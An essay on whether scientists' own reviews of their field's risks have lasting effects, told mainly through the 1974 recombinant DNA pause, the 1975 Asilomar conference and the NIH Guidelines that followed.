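# Do scientific societies' reviews of their own field's risks change anything?

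## What a self-review is and how to tell whether it changed anything

Scientists sometimes examine the dangers of their own research before a government or court requires it. They have done this for recombinant DNA (DNA made in a laboratory by joining pieces from different organisms), nanotechnology, particle colliders, artificial intelligence, human genome editing, influenza viruses and mirror life, a proposed kind of organism built from mirror images of the molecules that known life uses. The results have varied. In 1975, molecular biologists meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, drew up recommendations that became safety rules, which American laboratories still follow in much revised form in 2026. A panel of leading AI researchers met there in 2009 and produced only an interim report.

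The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) may soon replace the DNA rules it issued. It published a draft in August 2026, but the new policy would start only six months after a final version appears (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026), so the old rules remain in force.

Scholars read this history in opposite ways. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, concede that recent American events, including the 2014 incidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, seem to show that scientists cannot regulate themselves, but they take the early history of the NIH rules as evidence that self-regulation is feasible. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that the legacy of 1975 is a model of self-regulation rather than any specific rule, and that this model gave scientists autonomy in the short run but led to distrust later. They differ partly because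 Baskin and colleagues ask whether a rule worked, while Hurlbut asks how a democracy is affected when scientists write the rule.

### Terms and conveners

A self-review is a review of a field's risks started and mostly staffed by people who work in that field. It can produce a lasting rule, meaning a limit or duty that researchers still follow ten years later and that has survived at least one serious test. The clearest test is an open violation, and another is a strong commercial reason to ignore the rule.

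The main effect of a self-review can also be to reassure outsiders that the risk is small, whether or not that is true. The 2009 AI panel suggested something like this when it proposed explaining to the public "the overall comfort of scientists" about the more radical predictions (Horvitz and Selman, 2009, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*).

Reassurance can be correct, so the term is not an insult. In the 1970s some biologists insisted that cells carrying recombinant DNA posed no risk. Paul Berg and Maxine Singer, who helped to organise the 1975 meeting and took the possible hazard seriously, reported twenty years later in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) an overwhelming view that those biologists had been right. By then laboratories had run millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. A review that imposed no restrictions in 1975 would therefore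 have been right about the danger, although nobody had yet collected the evidence to show it.

Scientific societies in the strict sense, with members and elected officers, convened only some of the reviews. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences under Berg did the preparatory work for the 1975 meeting. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how the committee first asked for a pause in the research. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, recounts how the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, convened a large AI conference at Asilomar in 2017. Laboratories that run particle colliders have commissioned reviews of their own machines. In another case, an ad hoc group of researchers wrote a paper together. These conveners have very different powers and interests. For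 example, an advocacy institute cannot take away a researcher's grant, and a laboratory that reviews its own collider already wants to run it.

The word "Asilomar" obscures most of these differences, so it is a poor guide to what a meeting did. Hank Greely, a specialist in law and the biosciences, defines it in Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* as a process in which scientists call for a moratorium on their own research, pending a meeting to sort out the issues. That definition is fairly strict, and Greely doesn't always keep to it. He calls human reproductive cloning a "partial Asilomar" because scientists in the field almost all denounced it, though he recalls neither a formal call for a moratorium nor a meeting to define the issues. He calls the US government's 2014 funding pause on certain virus experiments a "kind of" Asilomar, although officials imposed it. He also counts a 2010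 conference on deliberate intervention in the climate as part of a "literal" Asilomar process because it took place there, although as far as he could tell it produced no call for a moratorium. The 2009 AI panel doesn't meet the definition either, since it didn't ask anyone to stop anything. Sundaram notes that people have also invoked an "Asilomar moment" for nanotechnology, geoengineering and AI.

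### Why scientists review themselves, and why they may judge badly

The simplest reason for scientists to review their own field's risks is that they know about them first. Grace (2015) points out in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study of the DNA controversy, that the people who raised the alarm were colleagues who understood a planned experiment well enough to see what might go wrong with it. They had no official duty to look for hazards.

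Conscience also matters, and following it sometimes requires a sacrifice. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Berg's laboratory, abandoned a promising thesis project after colleagues questioned its safety. Mertz later said, in an account Grace quotes, that even a minute chance of real danger was more responsibility than she wanted, and that the atomic bomb was on her mind.

Another motive is fear of what outsiders will do. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one of the four non-scientists who took part in 1975 recalls having to tell the scientists how severe society's sanctions would be if an organism escaped and did harm. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, spoke about legal liability on the last night. According to Grace, the talk frightened the audience and encouraged it to produce recommendations the next day.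 Speakers expressed a similar fear at a 1993 forum on scientific misconduct held by the research society Sigma Xi, warning that science had to fix its own problems or face outside regulation.

The main motive in 1975 is still disputed. Berg and Singer say the main aim was to protect laboratory staff, the public and the environment, though they also list avoiding restrictive national legislation among the good results. Sundaram asks whether the scientists were merely forestalling harsher rules by being visibly active. The motive matters less than it might seem for judging effects, because a strict rule is just as binding if scientists wrote it to avoid legislation by Congress. But the wish to look united can distort what a review publishes. In 1975, one working group wanted its full report printed, and the organisers refused because it might look like a minority report.

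The people best placed to see a danger also have the most to lose by finding one. Robert Pollack, the biologist who first challenged Berg's planned experiment, worked close to the new technique but did not need it. He thought he would probably have explained the danger away if he had needed it. In the interview that Grace quotes, he said that "a shade comes over your eyes when the problems affect your own work". Berg noticed that scientists readily saw risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. Grace considers the explanation that everyone simply knows more about their own work, but doubts it because discussion among well-informed experts should then have settled the differences quickly.

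Curiosity, like career interest, gives scientists a reason not to restrict their own research. The Genetic Literacy Project's essay repeats one scientist's praise for colleagues who held back despite "strong intellectual temptation". Commercial money came into molecular biology later. Berg and Singer welcomed the biotechnology industry but still saw its ties with universities as a challenge to openness and trust. When scientists met in 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, the campaign group GMWatch objected that the meeting's supporters included the drug company Amgen. The organisers replied that funders had no direct influence on its design or aims.

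Surveys partly support these anecdotes. In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) asked 127 life scientists at one American university how often a typical researcher in their field should consider a given risk, and how often they did so themselves. Most fell short of their own standard. Among postdocs, students and staff, only 1 of 24 met it for deliberate misuse of laboratory material, and 4 of 19 met it for accidents. Only seven participants in the whole survey thought that career pressures encouraged anyone to think about risk. Most participants rated their own laboratory's potential for harm as small or nil. That may well be accurate, since few worked with dangerous organisms, but many of them had hardly considered the question.

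In a survey of 404 experts in the United States and Canada, people who develop nanomaterials viewed nanotechnology more favourably than people who regulate it. *Scientists versus Regulators* (Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues, 2014) reports that 61 per cent of the scientists and engineers who develop nanomaterials thought the benefits greatly outweighed the risks, compared with 44 per cent of researchers who study health and environmental effects and 28 per cent of regulators. Self-interest may not explain the whole gap. Training could account for part of it, since 85 per cent of the developers worked only in the physical sciences, against 6 per cent of the regulators. *Politics and Scientific Expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993), a survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers, found that life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers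 did. Regulators also have their own reasons to see danger. Neither survey shows which group was right.

*Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* found that people who felt excited about a project, or knew its methods well, did not rate it as significantly less risky. This suggests that enthusiasm alone is not the problem, but it doesn't contradict Pollack's point, because liking a topic is different from having a career that depends on it. The study also found that two experts chosen at random agreed on only about five of eight possible ways to manage a project's risks. The choice of members for a small panel may therefore determine its conclusions, even if every member is honest.

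### Four tests

Since good intentions and expert knowledge guarantee so little, each review needs judging by what happened afterwards. Four questions do most of the work:

1. Did anyone with power over researchers adopt the recommendations?
2. Did researchers behave differently?
3. Did the change last, and did it survive a violation?
4. Would it have happened anyway?

Adoption is the easiest to check, because funders, journals and governments publish their rules. A review that recommends only "more research" will almost automatically pass this test, so what a review asked for matters as much as who agreed to it. Behaviour is harder to check. Greene and colleagues' respondents mostly accepted responsibility for risk but seldom thought about it, so postponed or redesigned experiments are better evidence than statements of support.

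A rule that loosens over time has not necessarily failed. Under the DNA recommendations, precautions were expected to relax as evidence accumulated, and Berg and Singer count that flexibility as a strength. This is different from a rule fading because nobody enforces it or because the first person to break it suffers no consequence. If nobody has yet wanted to break a rule, it is untested.

The last question is the hardest, as an invented case shows. Suppose that forty laboratories study a soil fungus, and their society recommends that nobody grow it in vessels larger than ten litres. Five years later, 38 of them comply, but 35 of those never owned a larger vessel, so the recommendation changed the practice of three laboratories at most. Now suppose instead that thirty had owned large vessels and 28 of those gave them up. In the second year, however, a manufacturer brought out a small reactor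 that did the same job for a third of the price, and laboratories in a country where nobody had heard of the recommendation scrapped their large vessels just as fast. The society may have achieved nothing, and nobody can rerun the five years without the recommendation to find out.

Political scientists met this problem in the study of treaties. States mostly keep their regulatory agreements, but Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that this may be because the agreements ask for little. They were replying to scholars who had concluded from the high compliance that enforcement hardly matters. They compare these scholars to a school board member who counts the wrong notes at orchestra concerts, finds no more of them after a 75 per cent cut in rehearsals, and decides that rehearsals are useless, when the orchestras may have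 switched to easier pieces. Downs and colleagues judge an agreement by its "depth", the difference between what it requires and what the parties would have done without it. They suggest estimating what the parties would have done from conditions at the time of signing or from the trend beforehand, and admit that both estimates are crude. In the fungus case, a comparison with the starting point is enough to detect the first illusion, but detecting the second requires a comparison with the other country.

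Scientists also choose which limits to propose. Grace reports that the 1974 call for a pause covered only a short list of experiments, partly so that colleagues would accept it. The pause still had some value, since some researchers gave up work they wanted to do. But full compliance with a self-imposed limit is weaker evidence of change than it looks.

A review that passes all four tests may still not have made anyone much safer. Grace imagines organisms escaping from a laboratory about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of escape. The precautions halve the problem if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but if it would destroy civilisation, they delay that by about a month.

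### The cases people remember

Asilomar is famous because something came of it. A committee that met twice and dissolved without a report leaves little for historians to find, so the well-known reviews probably include too many that had effects. Scandal may bias the selection the other way by making some failures memorable. Selecting cases by their outcome can change a study's conclusions. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Barbara Geddes retested the arguments of three respected studies in comparative politics that had selected cases this way. Using cases selected without regard to outcome, she reached different conclusions each time. Grace acknowledges a similar problem within a single case. The main actions around the 1975 Asilomar meeting largely achieved their immediate goals, but Grace had chosen those actions afterwards because they were important.

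A shortage of known successes is just as hard to interpret. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) asks whether few efforts to head off novel and distant dangers have succeeded because such efforts fail or because people rarely make them. Greely thought a couple of Asilomars were too few to support any conclusion about the method. More fields have tried it since, and comparing them can show what arrangements accompanied a rule that held, but not how likely the next review is to produce one.

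## Recombinant DNA: the 1974 pause and the 1975 Asilomar conference

### From a telephone call to a public letter

The best-known self-review began in June 1971, when Janet Mertz, a student in a summer course on animal viruses at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told her class what Paul Berg's group at Stanford hoped to do next. The group wanted to attach genes from SV40, a monkey virus, to a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosome) and put the combination into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which would then multiply the viral genes for study. Mertz told the class that the group was "almost on the verge of genetic engineering" (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

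Robert Pollack, who taught the course, was alarmed because SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in culture look like tumour cells, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. On 28 June he telephoned Berg to object. The virus had already reached people once by accident, according to the fullest account of the episode, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* by former NIH director Fredrickson (1991). Manufacturers had grown early polio vaccine in monkey kidney cells, and some lots contained SV40. A survey in 1961–62 found antibodies to the virus in many recipients. Nobody had shown that it gave them cancer, but the evidence was thin.

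Berg dismissed the worry at first, then consulted colleagues, and by the autumn had decided to postpone the risky step. The group still joined SV40 DNA to plasmid DNA in a test tube that October, but did not put the product into living bacteria. In 1972 Mertz found a much easier way to make such hybrids. Asked at a meeting whether they had gone into *E. coli*, Mertz said they had gone into the autoclave, a steam steriliser.

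Berg also arranged a meeting at Asilomar in January 1973, where about 100 scientists discussed the hazards of tumour viruses. They found no evidence that any virus then under study caused cancer in people. Francis Black of Yale argued that even five or ten deaths might be acceptable in exchange for progress against cancer. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, replied that the people who died might have had nothing to do with the research. Afterwards Berg had the Stanford laboratory's staff tested, and all of them had antibodies to SV40. None was ill, but ordinary laboratory practice had not prevented their exposure to the virus.

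Meanwhile the technique was becoming easy. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics, and *E. coli* copied the combined plasmid. Boyer described this in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small specialist meeting in New Hampshire. Two participants asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss hazards, and the discussion lasted about half an hour. A majority voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a study committee, and they agreed to publish the request. In the request, Singer and Söll wrote that nobody had yet established a hazard but that it would be prudent to study the question seriously.

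On Singer's suggestion, the Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues for a single day in April 1974. By then John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had worked with Cohen and Boyer to get *E. coli* to copy frog DNA, so the method clearly worked across distant species. Berg remembered one of the group, Norton Zinder, saying that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. They did so in a letter that they released at a press conference on 18 July 1974. Baltimore (2017), in *Asilomar*, reprints the text. The signatories asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment:

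- building new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes which those strains did not already have, or combinations of resistance unknown in nature;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

They asked colleagues only to weigh carefully any plan to put other animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked the director of the NIH to set up a committee to study the hazards, develop ways to limit the spread of the new molecules and write guidelines. Finally, they asked for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that they were judging potential rather than demonstrated risks, and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

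Eleven people signed the letter, although only seven had met as a committee. Cohen had asked to join the committee, but Berg had turned him down. When Cohen learned that it had no plasmid specialists, he threatened to write a separate letter, and Berg invited him to sign the committee's instead. As a result, Cohen and Boyer, whose research the pause would restrict, publicly agreed to it.

### Whether scientists kept the pause

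Baltimore, who signed the letter, says that everyone honoured the pause except for one known violation in the Soviet Union. Grace's case study found universal adherence. The Soviet exception is unsurprising, because an appeal to colleagues' consciences was unlikely to stop a secret state weapons programme. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes that the Soviet government had already begun one, FERMENT, that used recombinant DNA.

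Most scientists probably gave up little by complying, since the pause lasted about seven months and few laboratories had yet mastered the method. But some stopped work in progress. Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist at the University of Alabama, pledged to stop the plasmid experiments under way in his laboratory. He made the pledge in a 16-page memorandum to the signatories, and sent hundreds of copies to other biologists. The pause was partly compulsory in France, where the government's research agency imposed it through its review of grants that summer.

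An earlier, more private attempt at restraint had been less successful. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, had hybrid viruses that contained SV40 genes and wanted recipients of samples to acknowledge the hazard and promise to take precautions. Watson, whose laboratory wanted the viruses, responded by listing ways to force Lewis to hand them over. The NIH eventually adopted Lewis's scheme of signed memoranda, but Fredrickson records that a number of the researchers did not keep the agreement. The 1974 pause was easier to keep because it was short, and probably also because it was public. Biologists do experiments largely to publish them, and publishing a forbidden one would have revealed that they had broken the pause.

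### Four days at Asilomar

Berg chaired the organising committee and made the final choice of guests. The other active members were David Baltimore, Sydney Brenner, Richard Roblin and Singer. Fredrickson counts about 90 Americans and 60 people from twelve other countries, while *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* gives 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. Fredrickson lists sixteen journalists, who had promised not to file stories until the conference ended. The National Cancer Institute, part of the NIH, and the National Science Foundation paid for the conference, so the bodies that funded much of the research also funded the review of its risks.

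Three working groups were supposed to draft proposals before the conference. Richard Novick's group covered plasmids and phages (viruses that infect bacteria), Aaron Shatkin's covered animal viruses, and Donald Brown's covered DNA from animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. Novick's group brought a long, strict report with detailed classes of experiment, while Shatkin's arrived on the Sunday night without realising that it should already have written one. Shatkin's group then produced one page in which the majority proposed to proceed mostly under existing cancer-virus precautions, and another in which Lewis alone asked to wait until safer carriers existed.

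The conference opened on Monday 24 February 1975. Baltimore told the participants that if they could not reach a consensus, they had nobody else to turn to. They spent most of the next three days on science. The official programme, the National Academy of Sciences' *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), allotted Baltimore twenty minutes for the history and aims of the meeting and scheduled the ecology of plasmids to begin within the next twenty. Dworkin (1978) complains in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* that the chairs ignored questions about public policy or put them off until Wednesday night.

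The technical debate was heated. On Tuesday Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, asked which members of Novick's group had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted that they had too little. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for ending the pause without adopting the group's restrictions. Singer asked what had changed in six months. Watson never supported the pause again. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes his long campaign against legislation and his regret at having backed the pause.

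On Wednesday evening three lawyers spoke. Alexander Capron told the scientists that some regulation was necessary and that government would insist on a say in it. He also called their absorption in technical detail "counter-phobic behavior". Then Dworkin gave the talk on liability that frightened them, and mentioned that the secretary of labor might have final authority over their laboratories. He advised scientists who wanted to avoid outside control to regulate themselves too strictly rather than too loosely. The organisers worked on their statement most of that night.

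Participants received the text, about 2,500 words, at 8:30 on Thursday morning and had to finish by noon. Brenner forced an early vote on the proposition that the pause was over and work should proceed with safeguards. It passed overwhelmingly. The discussion became more contentious when it turned to the containment each kind of experiment would need. People proposed amendments faster than others could write them down, and when participants asked for more time, the chair reminded them of the deadline. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, complained of being "railroaded". When Berg finally asked for a show of hands on the whole provisional statement, Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. Four or five people, including Cohen, Lederberg and Watson, voted against it.

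The near-unanimous vote overstates how far participants agreed. Anderson, a scornful critic of the proceedings, voted in favour, and explained years later that there had been no time to consider the issues and so no basis for a wholly negative vote. The organisers then rewrote the text, using the votes and later written comments. They left out a section that the participants had not discussed, and put a model for monitoring compliance in an appendix to their report to the Academy. The statement that *Science* and *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in June therefore contained guidance for researchers but no way to check whether they followed it. The NIH's new committee had adopted the provisional version as interim rules for NIH-funded laboratories the day after the conference ended.

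### Matching containment to risk

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) sets out the organisers' scheme. Its central rule is that the effectiveness of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The scheme has four levels, each of which keeps the precautions of the levels below it. In the table, a "host" is the organism that receives the new DNA, and a "vector" is the plasmid or virus that carries the DNA into it.

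| Level | Kind of experiment | Laboratory precautions added | Host and vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazard can be assessed accurately and should be minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; plugged or mechanical pipettes; prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | New kinds of organism that should not be appreciably more harmful or behave differently in nature | No pipetting by mouth; staff-only access; safety cabinets for work that throws up fine droplets | Existing ones allowed, safer ones when available |
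| Moderate | Significant potential to cause disease or ecological disruption | Safety cabinets for transfers; gloves; filters on vacuum lines; air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards | Appreciably impaired ability to multiply outside the laboratory |
| High | Potentially severe disease or disruption | Air locks; changes of clothing; showers on leaving; treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested, with growth confined to the laboratory |

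The experiment that Mertz gave up in 1971 shows how the scheme works. For the feared accident to happen, a researcher would have to swallow or inhale some of the altered *E. coli*. The bacteria would then have to survive in the gut, or pass their plasmid to bacteria that already live there. Finally, the SV40 genes would somehow have to get from the bacteria into human cells and start a tumour. The bacteria might also spread to other people.

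Under the Summary Statement, anyone who joined DNA from an animal virus to a plasmid and grew it in bacteria needed a moderate-risk laboratory. The ban on mouth pipetting, which applied from the low-risk level upwards, made swallowing the culture unlikely. Safety cabinets caught droplets before anyone breathed them in, and low air pressure helped keep the rest in the room. The researcher also had to use a host and vector that had been shown to grow poorly outside the laboratory, which addressed the risks that the bacteria would survive in the gut or pass the DNA to other bacteria. No precaution addressed the last step, the transfer of DNA from gut bacteria to human cells, and the organisers admitted that scientists knew almost nothing about it.

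The requirement could fall as knowledge grew. If the researcher purified a piece of SV40 DNA and showed that it could not turn cells cancerous, the work could use existing vectors in a moderate-risk laboratory. It could move to a low-risk one once safer hosts and vectors became available. The requirement also depended on the source of the DNA. Random pieces of monkey DNA needed moderate-risk containment and a disabled host, because the DNA of warm-blooded animals might contain hidden viruses. Random pieces of frog DNA needed only a low-risk laboratory with the safest host and vector available. Researchers were not to clone toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens for the time being, or to grow more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products.

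The conference's most useful technical idea, though not an entirely new one, was biological containment, which means disabling the organism itself. Biologists can weaken the host so that it cannot survive in nature, and they can choose a vector that cannot move to another host. Brenner led a session on the idea on Tuesday afternoon, and a group of phage specialists stayed up that night and designed a safer phage on paper by morning.

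A calculation with invented figures shows the appeal of disabled strains. Suppose someone drops a flask and releases a million bacteria. If one in a hundred can establish itself outside the lab, 10,000 will. If the strain is so weak that only one in 100 million can, the chance that any survive is about 1 in 100. If a survivor then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing on its plasmid, the chance that the new genes reach another bacterium is about 1 in 100,000. Unlike gloves and cabinets, the weakened strain and the plasmid that rarely transfers keep working as barriers when people are careless. But multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the two barriers fail independently, and a mislabelled tube of ordinary bacteria with an ordinary plasmid would defeat both. The organisers insisted that researchers test disabled strains rigorously before relying on them.

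In February 1975 scientists were still building those strains. The vote had ended the pause, but anyone who wanted to carry out Mertz's plan still had to wait for a suitable host and vector. Many of the experiments deferred in 1974 were therefore still delayed for a while.

The scheme's weakness was its first step, estimating risk, because everything else depended on it. The organisers conceded that such estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". Fredrickson points out that many of the experiments that could have supplied better estimates were restricted. The organisers gave high priority to research on how laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world, but observed that molecular biologists did not generally do such work and would need help from specialists in infection and microbial ecology, few of whom had attended the conference.

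### Who was missing, and what nobody could discuss

In Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, Luis Campos, the historian who led the fiftieth-anniversary meeting, says people remember the 1975 conference in three conflicting ways: as a model of responsible self-government, as a needless disruption of science, and as an elitist exercise that shut people out. Watson came to see it as a needless disruption, and most later scholarly criticism develops the charge that it was elitist and exclusionary.

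Its earliest version reached the conference on Wednesday morning as an open letter from Science for the People, an organisation of politically radical scientists. Ausubel, Beckwith and colleagues wrote in *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA* that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate this development alone, and asked for the pause to continue until the public had a part in the decision. They worked in the field themselves. Jonathan Beckwith had led the first team to isolate a gene, and Ethan Signer had taught Mertz about the social dangers of genetic engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The conference did not formally discuss the letter, and Brenner later said that most people read it and threw it away.

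Berg invited one of these critics, Beckwith, who did not come. Jonathan King, another signer, said that having one left-winger among 150 people would have been "a set-up". Dworkin thinks staying away was their only practical course, because a dissenter who attended and lost would have lent the result moral authority. But they faced that choice because of whom the organisers had invited. Inviting one known opponent does not amount to public participation, and neither does having journalists present. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) treats the meeting as a performance of responsibility before witnesses. That description fits the journalists well, since they could watch and, later, report.

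The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, whose criticisms Fredrickson summarises, objected to how participants were selected, the unclear way of reaching decisions, the limits on discussion and the control of dissent. Krimsky suggested that the organisers could have sought nominations from bodies concerned with infectious disease and immunology, invited papers openly, and included environmental groups and organisations that protect workers' health. Anderson, who attended the conference, made a similar complaint, calling the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad" because hardly any had handled dangerous microbes. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) quotes an interview in which Zinder said that most of the early researchers in the field had very little training in microbiology and did not know the usual ways to avoid infecting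 themselves. Junior researchers, who do much of the bench work, also had little say. Brenner recalled that the real discussion was among "pretty old people" while the graduate students kept quiet.

The agenda, like the membership, was restricted. In the opening session Baltimore called recombinant DNA possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, and ruled that subject out of the discussion. Novick's group had wanted the final statement to call for an international treaty against altering microbes for military purposes. Cobb draws on the historian Susan Wright, who studied the tapes of the last morning. On the tapes, participants repeatedly tried to add that some experiments were too dangerous to do under any circumstances, and Berg and Baltimore resisted. Berg eventually offered a sentence saying that some experiments should not be done with the containment available "today".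 It passed easily because it left open whether those experiments might be acceptable later.

Human genetic engineering also stayed off the agenda, although it had dominated public worry about the new biology only a few years earlier. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* quotes a letter to Berg from Kenneth Quade of Pembine, Wisconsin, who wrote just before the conference to ask about the moral and political questions that scientists had told the public to discuss. The participants also did not ask whether recombinant DNA research should happen at all. Dworkin thought the question would have been meaningless by 1975, because the technique already existed and everyone was excited about it.

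Commercial interests were more involved in the field than the conference agenda suggested. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic techniques. Yi reports that Berg knew of the effort and had reservations about patenting academic work. One participant later regretted that the conference had done little or nothing about the effect of business-driven biotechnology on universities and society.

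Critics also say that scientists rated their own experiments as safe, as Berg himself noticed. Niels Jerne, an immunologist whom Berg would soon invite to help organise the conference, said in August 1974 that his laboratory's plan to put human antibody genes into bacteria was "entirely harmless". At Asilomar, specialists feared that outsiders would restrict their field and spare others. But the criticism only partly fits the working groups. The members of Novick's group, including Cohen, worked on plasmids and bacteria, and they wrote the most conservative report. Brown's group included people who were already cloning fruit-fly DNA, and it put the cloning of random fragments from animals in its highest hazard class. The published statement was milder, assigning the cloning of DNA from mammals and birds to moderate-risk laboratories and from most other animals to low-risk ones. Only the animal-virus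 group was clearly lenient towards its own field, and Lewis dissented within that group. Self-interest probably affected the open debate and the final text more than the preparatory work, for which small groups had months to think and wrote under their own names.

### The organisers' defence

Berg and Baltimore answer the complaint about the agenda by saying that its narrowness made agreement possible. Baltimore gave a version of this answer on the last morning, when someone asked why the weapons clause had disappeared. He said the omission was deliberate because the participants were split over whether the issue was a practical question or a philosophical one about the right to free inquiry. Berg's compromise sentence followed the same reasoning. Baltimore used the words "Science ruled" in 2017 to sum up the exclusion of weapons and human gene alteration.

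This account convincingly explains how the vote succeeded. The participants could barely settle how dangerous frog DNA was in the time they had. If they had also debated the limits of free inquiry, they would probably have left without agreeing on any rules, and the pause might have collapsed or dragged on with nothing to replace it. Human genetic engineering could wait because nobody could do it yet.

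The defence is weaker on weapons. Soon after the conference, Baltimore remarked at a meeting that a treaty would be a good idea, and an official of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency telephoned to say that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered new biological weapons. The organisers had dropped the subject partly because they did not know this. The convention took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). One sentence endorsing it might have satisfied Novick's group without a quarrel about free inquiry, though it would not have stopped the Soviet programme. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons and knew the subject well, could have told the organisers about the convention, but Cobb found no sign in the archives that anyone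 considered inviting him.

The organisers could have kept the agenda narrow and still invited a wider range of people. Experts on hospital infections, safety officers and laboratory technicians could have contributed to the question the organisers wanted to discuss, which was whether *E. coli* could escape and make people ill. Krimsky admits that opening up the process risked losing control of the issues. Although that is a fair reason not to hold a public assembly, it is a poor reason to leave out people who knew how infections spread.

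Hurlbut goes further and objects to self-regulation as a model. Baltimore has since conceded part of this objection. In his 2017 account, he says that the questions biology now raises about embryos and gene alteration are religious, ethical and moral, that they do not belong to scientists alone, and that answering them needs more public involvement. The same is harder to say of laboratory containment in 1975, where most of the important questions were technical. But people living near the laboratories would bear some of the risk, and nobody had asked them whether they accepted it. The Asilomar agreement bound only those who felt they had taken part in it, and several of the most determined critics had deliberately not taken part.

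## What became of the Asilomar rules, 1975 to 2026

### From recommendation to condition of funding

The Asilomar statement bound researchers only because the NIH's advisory committee, later called the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, adopted it as interim rules. The committee then spent more than a year turning the statement into detailed rules. Some biologists protested that the first draft, in the summer of 1975, was weaker than the statement, and the committee produced a stricter one in December.

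The NIH also held a public hearing. Yi recounts that Roy Curtiss, who had stopped his own plasmid experiments in 1974, warned that people might suspect scientists of having a stake in the rules they were drafting. Curtiss suggested that the NIH consult civic groups as well. Other speakers complained that the rules would not cover privately funded research. The NIH published its Guidelines in July 1976, largely following the experts' recommendations.

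The Guidelines are a condition of NIH funding, not a law. In 1976 they applied to research that the NIH paid for. A 1978 revision extended them to all recombinant DNA work at any institution that took NIH money for such work, whoever paid for the individual experiment. The NIH can suspend or end an institution's grants over a violation, so a careless researcher's colleagues and employers have a reason to be watchful.

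A researcher who wants to put a new gene into a disease-causing bacterium first classifies the experiment by risk and proposes a level of containment. The institutional biosafety committee then checks the classification, the laboratory and the staff's training, and can require further precautions. The committee must have at least five members, including at least two with no other connection to the institution. A few kinds of experiment also need approval from the NIH. The NIH's role was much larger in 1976, when it banned several classes of experiment outright and had to certify each disabled host and vector before anyone used it.

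Once the work starts, the institution must report significant accidents, illnesses and violations within 30 days, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. It must report immediately if a spill clearly exposes someone in a laboratory at biosafety level 2 of 4, or may have exposed someone at level 3 or 4.

### Cambridge and Congress

The public got a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, as the critics had wanted. Harvard planned to build a laboratory for moderate-risk experiments, some of its biologists objected, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called hearings in the summer of 1976. The city council halted the riskier classes of work for three months, then extended the halt. It also set up a review board, which Grace notes was made up mostly of non-scientists. One member, Sheldon Krimsky, later criticised how the Asilomar organisers had run their conference.

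The board spent months hearing from scientists who disagreed with one another. In January 1977 it recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH Guidelines with some additions, including a city committee to oversee it, and the council passed an ordinance to that effect in February. The board had accepted most of what the scientists had proposed, although many scientists at Asilomar had feared that outsiders would shut the field down. The ordinance also covered everyone in the city, including companies, which the NIH could not do.

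The Cambridge controversy did hinder some researchers. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard was competing to clone the human insulin gene, but Yi reports that after the controversy the group ended up cloning rat genes in a maximum-containment laboratory in Britain.

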